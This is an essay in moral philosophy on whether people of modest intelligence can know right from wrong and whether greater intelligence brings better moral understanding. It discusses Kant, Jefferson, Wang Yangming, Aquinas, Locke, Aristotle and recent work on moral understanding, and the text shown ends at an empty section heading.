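# Intelligence and moral insight: whether less intelligent minds can know moral truths, and whether more intelligent minds know them better

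## What does it mean to ask whether intelligence brings moral insight?

Asking whether intelligence brings moral insight raises two questions, whether a mind has to be clever to know right from wrong and whether a cleverer mind knows it better. Philosophers have argued over these questions since antiquity, and psychologists have studied them in children and adults. More recently, researchers have raised them about language models and superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain.

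Imagine a kitchen porter with an IQ of about 65. He reads with difficulty and needs help with money. Two colleagues lock a frightened trainee in the cold store as a joke. The porter sees at once that this is cruel, tells them to stop and lets the boy out. When someone asks him why it was wrong, he can only say that the boy was scared.

Arthur Seyss-Inquart was a lawyer who governed the occupied Netherlands for Nazi Germany and shared responsibility for deporting the country's Jews, most of whom the Nazis murdered. At Nuremberg, the American army psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the defendants an IQ test, and Seyss-Inquart scored 141, the second-highest result. Insanity does not easily explain his actions. Douglas Kelley, the prison psychiatrist, published a paper in 1946 that described the defendants as "essentially sane", though some were abnormal, according to The Paris Review's *The Nazi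 Mind*.

It is harder to say what went wrong in Seyss-Inquart. In his final statement to the court, he said he had had moral objections to the deportations. He then argued that mass evacuations must sometimes be justifiable, and pointed to the Allies' forced resettlement of Germans. He may never have really seen that the deportations were wrong, or he may have seen it, not cared enough to stop, and found the argument afterwards.

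### Access, insight and motivation

These two men raise three questions that people often run together. The first, access, is whether a mind of modest ability can reach moral truths at all. The second, insight, is whether more intelligence makes moral judgement more accurate. The third, motivation, is whether accurate judgement leads to right action. The porter is a reason to think that modest minds do have access, at least when the wrong is plain cruelty. Neither case settles the question of insight. A cleverer person might see everything the porter sees and a good deal more, and clever people might judge better on average even though Seyss-Inquart did great wrong. If Seyss-Inquart did see that he was doing wrong, his failure was one of motivation.

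Answering one of these questions does not settle another, as a comparison with other kinds of knowledge shows. Almost everyone can do small sums, and able mathematicians can go much further. If morality is like arithmetic, the answer is yes on both access and insight. Morality might instead be like recognising a friend's face, which almost everyone can do and which high intelligence does little to improve. Only a few people can understand quantum field theory. If morality is like that, less intelligent minds lack access and intelligence makes all the difference. If there are no moral truths, or no mind can find them, the answer to both questions is no.

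People with good moral judgement may or may not act on it. Some philosophers hold that sincerely judging an act to be one's duty necessarily brings some motivation to do it (motivational internalism), but even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes, temptation or fear can outweigh that motivation. People can also act rightly while judging wrongly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. In the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's account, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Unprincipled Virtue* discusses, praise and blame depend on whether a person has good motives and responds to the right sorts of reasons.

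American law already treats these matters separately. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, Justice Stevens wrote that such people "frequently know the difference between right and wrong", which concerns access. He also listed what they find harder. His examples include logical reasoning, learning from experience and understanding other people's reactions, which all bear on insight in less obvious cases, and controlling impulses, which bears on whether a person acts on what he knows. The passage draws on clinical definitions to support an argument about punishment and is not an experimental finding, but it divides the subject sensibly.

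### Two senses of intelligence

General intelligence is a broad ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many subjects. In people, IQ tests estimate it. The test in the Atkins case was the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, then the standard American instrument. The examiner adds up the points from a set of different subtests and converts the total to a scale that runs from 45 to 155, with the average at 100. Between 1 and 3 percent of the population score at or below 70 to 75, the usual cutoff for the intellectual part of a diagnosis of intellectual disability. (The diagnosis also requires limitations in everyday skills such as communication, self-care or work.)

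An IQ score therefore ranks a person relative to other people. It doesn't measure an amount of intelligence, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. The scale is also of little use for minds far outside the human range, because there is no population to compare them with. Even within that range, experts can disagree about a person's intelligence. The defence psychologist measured Daryl Atkins's IQ at 59, while the prosecution's expert, who gave him no intelligence test, judged him to be of "average intelligence, at least".

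Instrumental intelligence, which is narrower, is skill at finding effective means to any given goal. Running an occupied country and committing fraud both take plenty of it. An able swindler needs to know what his victims believe about right and wrong, but he doesn't need any true moral beliefs of his own.

Much of the argument about intelligence and morality depends on which of these two things people mean by intelligence. If they mean skill at finding means to a goal, there is little reason to expect it to bring moral insight, because a planner takes the goal as given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence in roughly this sense. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). It is more reasonable to expect moral insight from a general ability to learn and reason,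 since that ability can be applied to moral questions.

### What there is to be right about

"More accurate" also needs explaining, because moral judgements can be accurate only if there are moral truths, and philosophers disagree over whether there are any.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, slavery was wrong even in places where everyone approved of it. A common reply is that anyone who grew up in such a place would have approved too, so nobody can claim to know that slavery is wrong. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, answers that by the same reasoning nobody could claim to know that the earth is round, because anyone who had grown up in a society of flat-earthers would have believed it was flat. Yet people do know that it is round. His argument assumes that there are moral truths,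 so it does not prove realism, but it makes it hard to accept that such truths exist and still deny that anyone knows them.

On a realist view, better moral understanding means having more true moral beliefs, fewer false ones and a better grasp of the reasons. A more intelligent mind could understand ethics better in the same way that it could understand geology better.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a point of view. Suppose a man defends his society's rule that women must veil their faces, and a foreigner condemns it. On the relativist reading, each may be expressing knowledge of what his own culture accepts. Better moral understanding then means a better grasp of one's own code and of what it implies in difficult cases. A brilliant outsider could master both codes, as a linguist masters two grammars, without discovering which one is correct. The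 philosopher G. E. Moore objected in 1912 that if relativism were true, the two men would not be disagreeing, since each would be talking about something different. Yet they do seem to be disagreeing.

Expressivists avoid Moore's objection by denying that moral claims describe facts. On their view, to call an act wrong is to express an attitude against it, and people can clash in attitude without disagreeing about any fact, as Charles Stevenson argued in the 1940s. Some expressivists still call moral claims "true", in a thin sense that does not imply that the claims accurately describe a moral reality. Better moral understanding then has to mean having attitudes that rest on correct information, are consistent with one another and survive reflection, rather than matching moral facts more closely. Intelligence should help with all of these, but it cannot settle a conflict between two people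 who are equally informed and equally consistent and still opposed.

Constructivists think there are moral truths, but that a procedure of reasoning makes them true. In John Rawls's version, the principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they did not know what their place in society would be. Better moral understanding means carrying out the procedure better, so intelligence seems likely to help. Whether better reasoners would agree depends on where the procedure starts. If it starts from standards that every reasoner shares, they should converge. If it starts from each agent's own values, as it does for some constructivists, two flawless reasoners could reach opposite verdicts and both be right.

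Whichever view is correct, intelligence can improve moral verdicts because many of them depend on non-moral facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, and cleverer people may get more of these facts right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can agree that the death penalty has no general deterrent value and still disagree about whether it is ever just, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes. So if intelligent people did reach better verdicts on public policy, that might show only that they knew more about policy.

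### Knowing that an act is wrong, and understanding why

Suppose the porter knew that the cold-store joke was wrong. Did he also understand why? Moral knowledge is knowing that an act is right or wrong, however one came to know it. Moral understanding is grasping why the act is right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this understanding is anything more than knowledge.

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that it does. She set out her account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restates it as a set of six abilities. Applied to the porter, who understands why the joke was wrong only if he sees that it was wrong because it terrified the boy for fun, they are the abilities to:

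1. follow someone else's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain why in his own words;
3. conclude that it was wrong from the fact that it terrified the boy for fun;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as mocking a trainee's stammer in front of customers;
5. give the right reason on learning that the joke was wrong;
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

Hills illustrates the difference between knowledge and understanding with Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. She learned this from her friend Mary, who has thought hard about the subject. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong. But she can't work out whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers keep in better conditions. Understanding, for Hills, resembles know-how. People acquire it through practice, as they learn to swim,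 and can rarely pick it up just from an explanation. It matters because it lets a person judge correctly in new circumstances and do the right thing for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told him to, he acts rightly, but on this view his action has no moral worth.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, rejects this picture. She holds that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Someone with this ability gains moral knowledge when they meet the relevant evidence, much as someone with colour vision knows colours by looking. They can do so by reasoning, but also through perception, imagination and emotional response. Her central case is Julie, who is honest, caring and kind, and who does the right thing in every situation because she responds to the features that matter. Julie is not much good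 with abstract scenarios, and if pressed for a reason she may only shrug and say that "it would be unkind not to help". Sliwa thinks that Julie has deep moral understanding all the same. She also cites George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. Orwell watched the condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle and saw for the first time, without reasoning his way to it, that it was wrong to cut a healthy life short.

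Sliwa says that Eleanor merely lacks knowledge. Mary knows about the crowded stalls, the diet and the journey to slaughter, while Eleanor knows only that there is cruelty of some sort. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, doubts that more information would be enough. A patient can believe everything a doctor says about how acid reflux worsens asthma and still not see how one leads to the other. This looks right, and it counts against the idea that understanding is just a large quantity of knowledge. Croce also finds the case of Julie compelling, which is consistent with this point because Julie does see how the features of a situation bear on what to do, and she can do the same in new situations. In practice she has something very like Hills's fourth ability, although she can't put what she sees into words.

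Intelligence matters more on Hills's account because the six abilities are largely exercises of general intelligence. They overlap heavily with the U.S. Supreme Court's list of what people with intellectual disability find difficult: processing information, communicating, abstracting from mistakes, and reasoning logically. On her account, someone who is weak in these things therefore has less moral understanding. The porter, who can say that the boy was scared but might not manage the comparison with the stammer, understands only in part. On Sliwa's account, weak reasoning rules out only one way of gaining moral knowledge, and a person may make up for it by being especially sensitive to how others feel. *Idealization in moral understanding* notes that Sliwa counts even a gut feeling of wrongness as an instance of moral understanding.

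The two accounts are closer on hard questions, such as how many refugees a community should accept, or whether the only dose of an untested Ebola drug should go to the foreign volunteer or the local doctor. Sliwa accepts that people could answer these only through careful reflection, and that bad reasoners are prone to mistakes about them.

Hills's account also does not imply that anyone who argues well has moral understanding. The abilities count only if the moral claim is true and the reason given for it is the real one, so Seyss-Inquart's case for mass evacuation, however skilfully he made it, was no evidence of moral understanding. Some philosophers would give explanation an even smaller role. Dishaw, in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that being able to explain why acts are right or wrong is not enough, and that a person must also grasp how a fact supports doing one thing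 rather than another. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, treats moral grasp as a kind of knowledge that rests on moral appreciation, which he connects to virtue and feeling.

The choice between these accounts affects what a psychologist should measure. A test that scores the reasons people give for their verdicts comes close to measuring Hills's abilities, and people with better verbal and reasoning skills will tend to score higher on it. A test that scores only what people decide in situations they actually face would give Julie full marks.

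## Why have many philosophers held that any ordinary mind can know right from wrong?

Immanuel Kant thought that people could know what to do without his difficult system of moral philosophy. In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that common human reason "needs no science and philosophy" to know how to be honest and good. He thought an ordinary person has as good a chance of judging rightly as a philosopher, and perhaps a better one, because irrelevant considerations easily confuse philosophers.

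Writers as different as a Ming dynasty general and an Anglican bishop have held that any ordinary mind can know right from wrong, often by comparing simple people with scholars. By "simple" they usually meant uneducated. Sticker (2014), in *How can Common Rational Capacities Confirm the Correctness of the Deduction*, takes Kant's "common" capacities to be those that do not depend on privilege, special education, philosophical insight or outstanding cognitive ability. A farm labourer who never went to school can have these capacities and also a very quick mind, so trusting his conscience is different from trusting that of a kitchen porter who finds reasoning itself difficult. Some of these philosophers meant to include people like the porter, and others never considered them.

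Kant gives the example of a man in difficulties who wonders whether to make a promise he does not mean to keep. It is hard for him to tell whether the lie would be prudent, because that depends on who finds out and how much their distrust later harms him. He can more easily tell whether it would be right, by asking whether he could want everyone in difficulties to make false promises. He sees that he could not, because nobody would then believe a promise and the lie would gain him nothing. Kant says that this takes no "well-informed shrewdness", and that a man with no experience of the world can do it. On this account, instrumental intelligence helps people judge what is prudent, but they need very little of it to know their duty.

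Kant adds that ordinary people do not put the test to themselves in such general terms, but always have it before their eyes. Sticker describes their insight as unreflective, meaning that it appears in their judgements about particular cases and they cannot explain what makes those judgements correct. This description fits the porter fairly well. He would not have all six of the abilities Hills lists, but on Kant's account he may still know everything he needs to know to do his duty.

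The test is harder to apply than it looks, however. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that it is useless without some rule for describing the act. Suppose the man describes his plan as lying to this particular lender, about this sum, in the week when his daughter needs medicine. Promises would survive if everyone in exactly that position lied. Choosing the right description already takes judgement, and Kant says that people need a power of judgement "sharpened through experience" to see where moral laws apply. A defender can reply that honest people choose the obvious description, and that only someone looking for an excuse would choose the narrower one. That reply is convincing for false promises, but less convincing for a complicated tax scheme, where honest people may not know whether they are deceiving anyone.

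Kant also thought that ordinary judgement could be corrupted. Innocence is splendid, he wrote, but "easily seduced". When duty conflicts with their wish to be happy, people start to argue that the rule is not so strict or does not apply to them. Kant thought they needed philosophy to protect them against this, although it teaches them no new duties.

### Plain men, ploughmen and peasants

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman who later became Bishop of Durham, had made a similar claim in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He imagined a "plain honest man" asking himself, before he acts, whether what he is about to do is right or wrong. Butler had no doubt that almost any fair man would answer correctly in almost any circumstances. He considered two possible exceptions, superstition and partiality to ourselves. He allowed that the first might be a real exception but rejected the second, because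 he thought such partiality was a kind of dishonesty.

Butler's claim depends heavily on the word "honest". If we conclude that a man was not being honest whenever he gets the answer wrong, no case could count against the claim. It is useful only if we can tell that someone is honest before we know his verdict. Sometimes we can, for instance when he has nothing to gain either way.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid tried to explain how ordinary minds can know right from wrong. In *Morals*, an essay of 1788, he held that moral reasoning, like reasoning in any science, rests on first principles, and that a person of sound and mature mind sees their truth without proof. He also thought that a system of morals is more like botany than geometry. A student who skips the early theorems in geometry cannot prove the later ones, but someone can recognise an oak without having studied ferns. In the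 same way, a person can know that ingratitude is wrong without having learned the rest of ethics. If Reid is right, a weak grasp of long arguments does much less harm in morals than in mathematics.

Thomas Jefferson gave the best-known version in a letter of August 1787 to his nephew Peter Carr, printed in Wythepedia's *Jefferson-Carr Correspondence*. Carr was a student in Virginia and was attending lectures on moral philosophy. Jefferson told him that they were a waste of time. "State a moral case to a ploughman and a professor", he wrote, and the ploughman will decide it as well, and often better, because artificial rules have not led him astray. The moral sense is as much a part of a person as an arm or a leg, and exercise strengthens it. It needs some guidance from reason, but only a little, less even than common sense. This last remark goes beyond schooling and would cover the porter.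 (Jefferson still sent Carr a reading list on morality, with Cicero and Locke on it, and recommended Laurence Sterne's novels above everything else.)

Even if Jefferson was right that a ploughman judges moral cases as well as a professor, both may judge badly. Jefferson enslaved more than six hundred people over his lifetime, though he may have known better, since he wrote elsewhere that slavery was unjust. But many white Virginians, ploughmen and professors alike, saw little wrong with slavery. Agreement between the two groups about such a case could come from equal access to moral truth or from the shared prejudices of their time.

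The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch defended simple people in a different way. In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), she complained that moral philosophers had forgotten or explained away certain facts, among them that "an unexamined life can be virtuous". She thought philosophy had to do justice to both Socrates and the virtuous peasant. Her account of moral life centres on attention, by which she meant looking at another person justly and lovingly. In her main example, a mother-in-law finds her son's wife common and noisy. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see the young woman as fresh and spontaneous. Murdoch makes the mother-in-law intelligent and self-critical, but her judgement improves because she is willing to look again, which doesn't require high intelligence. Murdoch thought this kind of attention was still difficult because selfish fantasy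 gets in the way, so she can think that goodness is rare without thinking that only clever people achieve it.

### Wang Yangming's gold

Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Chinese official and general, came to trust ordinary minds after a failed experiment. The orthodox philosophy of his day followed Zhu Xi, who held that almost everyone needs to study the classics carefully, ideally with a wise teacher, before they can reliably know what is virtuous. Zhu also taught that the same underlying pattern runs through all things and that people should investigate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* relates that the young Wang and a friend took this literally, as Zhu probably had not intended, and tried to find the pattern in some bamboo. The friend fell ill on the third day and Wang on the seventh, and they concluded that they lacked the energy to become sages. Years later,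 in exile, Wang decided that he had been looking in the wrong place and that the source of moral insight was in his own mind.

Wang Yangming called the ability to know right from wrong *liangzhi*, which translators render as innate or pure knowing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming (1472—1529)*, he thought that everyone has it without learning it and nobody can lose it, though selfish desires can hide it. It is a capacity to judge what a situation calls for, so someone who exercises it fully will be good even without much education. As evidence, Wang used an example from the ancient philosopher Mencius. Wang's *Inquiry on the Great Learning* (translated in *Dynamic Idealism in Wang Yang-ming*) says that even a "small man" who sees a child about to fall into a well cannot help feeling alarm and pity.

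A disciple asked Wang Yangming how Confucius and much lesser men could all count as sages. Wang replied, as Ching (1971) describes in *To Acquire Wisdom*, that sages are like pieces of gold. One piece may weigh a single tael, a little over an ounce, and another ten thousand, but both are pure gold because of their quality. People differ in capacity as the pieces differ in weight. The less talented may need a hundred efforts where others need one, but they can reach the same purity. Wang compared scholars who try to become sages by piling up knowledge to someone who adds lead and brass to gold to make it heavier.

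This is the most useful of these pictures for thinking about intelligence, because Wang admits that minds differ in power and says what the difference affects. The one-tael sage may know little about ceremonies or institutions. Wang did not think this mattered much, since a sage can ask when the need arises, as Confucius did on entering the grand temple. On this view, the porter could be a small piece of very pure gold without necessarily being able to run a province.

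Wang's critics thought he had made moral knowledge too easy. In the eighteenth century, Dai Zhen charged him and other Neo-Confucians with encouraging people to mistake their own opinions for the judgments of an infallible moral sense. *Dynamic Idealism in Wang Yang-ming* reports that some of Wang's followers did commit "evil in the name of innate knowledge". Wang could reply that innate knowing is clear only in someone who has worked hard to remove selfish desires, and that he examined himself when people criticised him. But if two sincere people disagree, each can only suppose that such desires still cloud the other's mind.

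Another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that some people apparently never feel compassion for anyone. If Wang says that their innate knowing is merely hidden, his claim becomes as hard to test as Butler's. Such people need not be unintelligent, so if they do lack moral insight, low intelligence does not explain it.

### If everyone has duties, everyone must be able to know them

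Butler, Jefferson and Wang mostly describe ordinary people as they see them. Kant also gives a reason for thinking that ordinary people must be able to know right from wrong. He says one could have guessed in advance that knowledge of "what every human being is obliged to do, hence to know" would be within everyone's reach. Reid argued similarly that the path of duty has to be plain because every man has to walk in it. The argument is that morality binds everyone of sound mind, however clever or dull, and that no duty binds a person who is unable to know of it. Everyone must therefore be able to know their moral duties.

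The second premise is the obvious one to doubt. In the 1840s, doctors in Vienna went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies without disinfecting their hands, and many mothers died of infection. Before anyone had discovered the connection, the doctors could not have known that they ought to disinfect their hands. It seems natural to say that they still ought to have done so, but that their ignorance excuses them. If so, people can have duties they do not know about.

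Kant's defenders have a good answer to this example, which is that the doctors knew the moral principle of not endangering their patients and lacked only a medical fact. The argument is about principles. If someone could never recognise a principle, however carefully they thought, it could not guide them and it would be unreasonable to blame them for breaking it, so it is hard to see what calling it their duty would add.

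Suppose a man who cannot grasp the idea of privacy reads his sister's diary aloud to visitors. She may forgive him at once and still think he wronged her. A moral realist may agree with her, in which case some moral truths about a person's own conduct could be beyond that person's understanding.

Even if we accept both premises, they show only that each person can know his own duties, and these might become fewer as ability declines. If the porter cannot understand some duty, perhaps he does not have it. To get a set of truths that everyone can know, we have to add that some duties are the same for all. Kant adds this, since he thinks that the rule against lying binds every rational being. But then the shared duties must be simple enough for the least able responsible person to grasp. They will include the duties not to torment people, steal from them or break promises to them.

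Many moral truths fall outside that core. The porter will never have to decide who gets the only dose of an untested Ebola drug, so the argument does not imply that he could work out the answer. Aquinas and Locke both held that some precepts need the learned to explain them, and Kant's argument is compatible with this. Jurors and voters are a harder case because they sometimes have to decide difficult questions even if they are not good at them. Reid thought that difficult cases seldom arise in practice. When they do, he said, an unlearned man who uses the best means he has to find out his duty, and then acts on what he finds, may be mistaken but has done nothing immoral. Anyone can understand the duty to try one's best, even though some who try may be unable to find the right answer.

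The argument also cannot show how much intelligence the core requires. "Everyone of sound mind" means something like everyone we can hold responsible, and we do not hold people responsible if they cannot tell right from wrong at all. We should therefore expect everyone in the group to have some ability to tell right from wrong. To find out whether the group includes a man with an IQ of 65 or a child of five, we have to study such people.

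### Would it be unfair if cleverness mattered?

Jefferson also argued that God would have been "a pitiful bungler" to make right conduct depend on scientific learning, since very few people have any and the rest would have had nothing to guide them. Being born without a fair chance of being good seems much worse than being born without a talent for music.

Kant similarly held that a good will keeps its full worth even if the person who has it lacks natural gifts and achieves nothing, despite trying as hard as he can to do right. Intelligence, he thought, is good only when a good will directs it. So no gift that nature distributes unequally can make one person morally better than another.

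Bernard Williams, an English philosopher who distrusted this view, explained its appeal in *Moral Luck* (1976). The view presents the moral life as "a career open not merely to the talents" but to one talent that all rational beings have in the same degree, which is consoling to anyone who feels that the world is unfair. Williams thought the consolation was false, because luck also helps determine what kind of person someone is. He added that even if luck could not affect moral worth, this would console people only if moral worth mattered more than everything that luck does distribute.

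The argument from unfairness doesn't prove that everyone can know moral truths, because unfair things happen. Some children have cruel parents, for example. Jefferson could infer what is true from what would be unfair because he believed in a competent creator. Without that belief, the unfairness of an arrangement is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Butler relied less on religious beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy* notes that many of his arguments require no religious commitment.

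Jefferson's theory is not very fair either. He says in the same letter that people receive the moral sense "in a stronger or weaker degree", just as some have stronger limbs. If moral insight depends mainly on feeling, a clever man born with little sympathy can complain of bad luck, just as the porter could if it depended mainly on intellect. Wang's gold analogy has a similar problem, since someone who needs a hundred efforts where others need one has a much harder life, even if he reaches the same purity.

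The argument is stronger as a claim about what morality may demand of people. In *Making Morality Work* (2018), the American philosopher Holly Smith asks whether a moral code has to be one that people can use, given how often they are mistaken or uncertain. One reason to think so is that a successful moral life should be open to everyone, including the slow and the badly informed.

Smith sees serious drawbacks in rewriting morality to suit people who cannot apply its principles. For example, few of us can work out how to follow a principle that requires us to do whatever most improves everyone's welfare. We could replace it with a short list of simple rules, but the rules would give the wrong answer in unusual cases, and people would still make mistakes in applying them. She prefers to keep the demanding principle as the account of what makes acts right, and to add simpler guides for people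 who cannot apply it directly. Someone who follows the best guide available to him may do the wrong thing without deserving blame.

This is a sensible way to be fair to people of limited ability, but it only protects them from blame and does not help them know which acts are right. A constructivist could go further. If moral principles are the ones that people could reasonably demand of one another, a principle that many of them could never grasp might not count as a moral principle at all, and fairness would help determine what is true. For a realist, how hard a moral truth is to know does not depend on what would be fair, so this argument alone cannot show that everyone can know even one moral truth.

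### Huckleberry Finn

The last argument begins with someone who does the right thing without a correct theory to support him. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a poorly educated boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Jim says that once he is free he will save up to buy his wife, and that they will then buy their children or, if the owner refuses to sell, get someone to steal them. Huck is shocked, because the children belong to a man who has never done him any harm. His conscience troubles him, and he paddles off to report Jim. Two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He says white, and lets them believe there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong, and supposes he was too weak to do right.

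In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett treats Huck's dilemma as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All the reasons Huck can think of favor turning Jim in, and he has only his feelings against it. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who also had a bad morality but let it override whatever sympathy he had. Bennett advises us to keep checking our principles against our sympathies, though he does not think sympathy should always win.

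On Bennett's account, Huck is lucky in his feelings and has little or no moral insight. Nomy Arpaly gives him more credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that he helps Jim for the right reason and not merely out of squeamishness. During their weeks on the raft, he has talked with Jim, listened to his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person like himself. That is why he helps, though he could not put it into words. If Arpaly is right, a person can respond to what matters morally without having a theory about it, and even while accepting a false one. This is close to what Murdoch meant by attention.

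But Huck does not believe that helping Jim is right, and philosophers normally hold that a person cannot know something he does not believe. This is a serious objection to using Huck as evidence that simple people know right from wrong. Arpaly's defenders can reply that he does know a good deal that bears on the matter, including that Jim trusts him, that Jim misses his children, and that he would feel just as bad if he gave Jim up. He does not conclude from this that helping Jim is right, but most people in ordinary situations have no false theory in their way, and for them the same sensitivity would lead to a true belief. The porter, for example, saw that the trainee was frightened and concluded that the joke was cruel.

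I find no fault with that reply as far as it goes, but it covers only some cases.

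## Which moral questions call for more than ordinary intelligence?

Even philosophers who trust ordinary minds have mostly accepted that some moral questions are harder than others. Huckleberry Finn had to decide what to do about one man, whom he had lived beside for weeks. A minister deciding how much nuclear waste to leave for people born a thousand years from now cannot get to know them, and sympathy alone will not tell her how to weigh their safety against cheap electricity today. These philosophers disagree about what makes the hard questions hard, and people don't always struggle with them for lack of intelligence.

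### Rules that only the wise work out

In his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas sorted the moral rules in the law of Moses by how easily people can see the reasons for them (in English as New Advent's *The moral precepts of the old law*). He held that all of these rules agree with natural reason. In his view, the most general ones, such as that one should do evil to no man, are so evident that nobody can be mistaken about them. Even an uneducated man, he thought, can easily grasp the reasons for the Ten Commandments, but people occasionally go wrong about them, so somebody has to lay them down. Only the wise can see the reasons for the remaining rules, such as the duty to stand up in the presence of the old, and they have to teach these rules to everyone else.

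Aquinas thought that the wise derive these further rules from the commandments. From the ban on stealing, for instance, they derive bans on false weights and on lending money at interest. This is difficult because it requires considering many circumstances carefully. He says not everyone is competent to do so, just as not everyone can follow the detailed conclusions of a science.

Small children learn to stand up for an old man, but it takes work to see why one should. Many people will therefore have moral knowledge of such rules without much understanding of them.

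The ban on interest is a better example of a hard question, though a more awkward one for Aquinas. He argued elsewhere that people use up money by spending it, as they use up wine by drinking it, so a lender who wants the sum back and a fee for its use is selling the same thing twice. It takes several steps to get from "do not steal" to that conclusion, and most people now think the argument fails, at least for ordinary loans. When only the wise can work out the answer to a question, everyone else has to rely on them to catch any mistakes.

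Aquinas thought some moral errors had causes other than difficulty. In the preceding question, *Of The Precepts Of The Old Law*, he says that human reason could not go astray about universal principles in the abstract, but that the habit of sinning obscures what to do in particular cases. Many people had come to think that evil things were lawful, though some of them may have been able to follow the reasoning.

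### Locke's missing proof

The English philosopher John Locke thought that people could prove moral truths as rigorously as geometrical ones. His main example in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690) is "Where there is no property there is no injustice". This follows because property is a right to something, and injustice is the violation of that right. Locke said he was as certain of this as he was that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles.

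The proof is certain only because its conclusion follows from Locke's definitions. When the porter's colleagues locked the trainee in the cold store, they took nothing he owned. On those definitions, the joke was unjust only if the trainee's freedom to leave the room counts as property. Locke's phrase "a right to anything" is broad enough to cover it, but then the proposition means little more than that injustice is the violation of rights, and we still have to find out which rights people have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Moral Philosophy*, Locke gave only one other example in the *Essay* and never produced the full system, although his friend William Molyneux pressed him to. Some scholars now think he never meant the claim as strongly as it sounds.

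Locke is more convincing about why long moral arguments go wrong. A geometer can draw a figure that stays the same while she works, but a moral reasoner has only words, and he can drop part of what he meant by a word halfway through an argument without noticing. Locke compares the problem to adding up a long column of figures. Each step is easy, but almost nobody could keep track of them all without written numerals, which help people remember where they are in the sum rather than see that two and three make five. So a person might judge every step of a moral argument well and still get lost in the whole, and writing the argument down and taking more time over it might help him as much as greater intelligence would.

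In *The Reasonableness of Christianity* (1695), Locke concluded that most people would never learn their duties by proof, because they lacked the "leisure or capacity for demonstration". He compared expecting them to do so with expecting every day-labourer and dairy-maid to become a perfect mathematician. He thought they needed plain commands, and that the Gospel supplied them.

Locke gives less support than he seems to for the idea that hard moral questions need unusual intelligence, because much of what his labourers lacked was time and schooling. A dairy-maid who starts work at four in the morning may be as clever as Locke but have little time to study. In the *Essay*, he even says that God has given people faculties "sufficient to direct them", if they will use them seriously when their work allows.

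Locke also noticed that people readily accept many truths they could never have discovered, and that thinking men of fifty or sixty hear something for the first time and wonder how they missed it. John Rawls took years to develop his account of choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society, but a student can follow the basic idea in ten minutes. A moral question may therefore require exceptional intelligence from the first person to answer it, but only ordinary intelligence from those who learn the answer later.

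### Why there are no wise young men

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that hard practical questions call for experience, which a quick mind does not supply. He observed that young men become good mathematicians, but nobody thinks a young man can have practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. A boy can grasp mathematics because it is abstract, whereas conduct concerns particular cases that become familiar only with time. Aristotle adds that someone who simply knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light.

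Imagine a brilliant student of nineteen who has to decide whether her grandfather should move into a care home. She can reason faultlessly about his freedom and his safety. She may not know that a proud man who says he is managing has quite possibly stopped cooking. A clever person probably learns more from each year than a dull one does, so experience and intelligence are not wholly separate, but she still needs the years. (Novels may supply some of what is missing, which would be a point in favour of Jefferson's advice to his nephew to read Sterne.)

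Aristotle goes further by distinguishing cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever aims one has, which is close to what we have called instrumental intelligence. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but in someone with bad aims Aristotle calls it "mere smartness". Practical reasoning has to start from some view of what is best, and Aristotle thought that wickedness distorts this view. On his account, a clever villain fails to see the right answer, rather than seeing it and ignoring it, because he starts from a mistaken view of what is best.

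Good people can also reason from wrong premises. In his *Politics*, Aristotle recommended a law against rearing deformed children. Locke complained that reason had failed to convince even the civilised parts of the ancient world that it was a crime for parents to leave unwanted babies out to die. The argument against doing so is short, and the Athenians, whom Locke thought as quick-witted as any people on earth, could certainly have followed it. But many of them did not hold the premise that a newborn child's life matters enough to make this wrong.

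### Long arguments and bad premises

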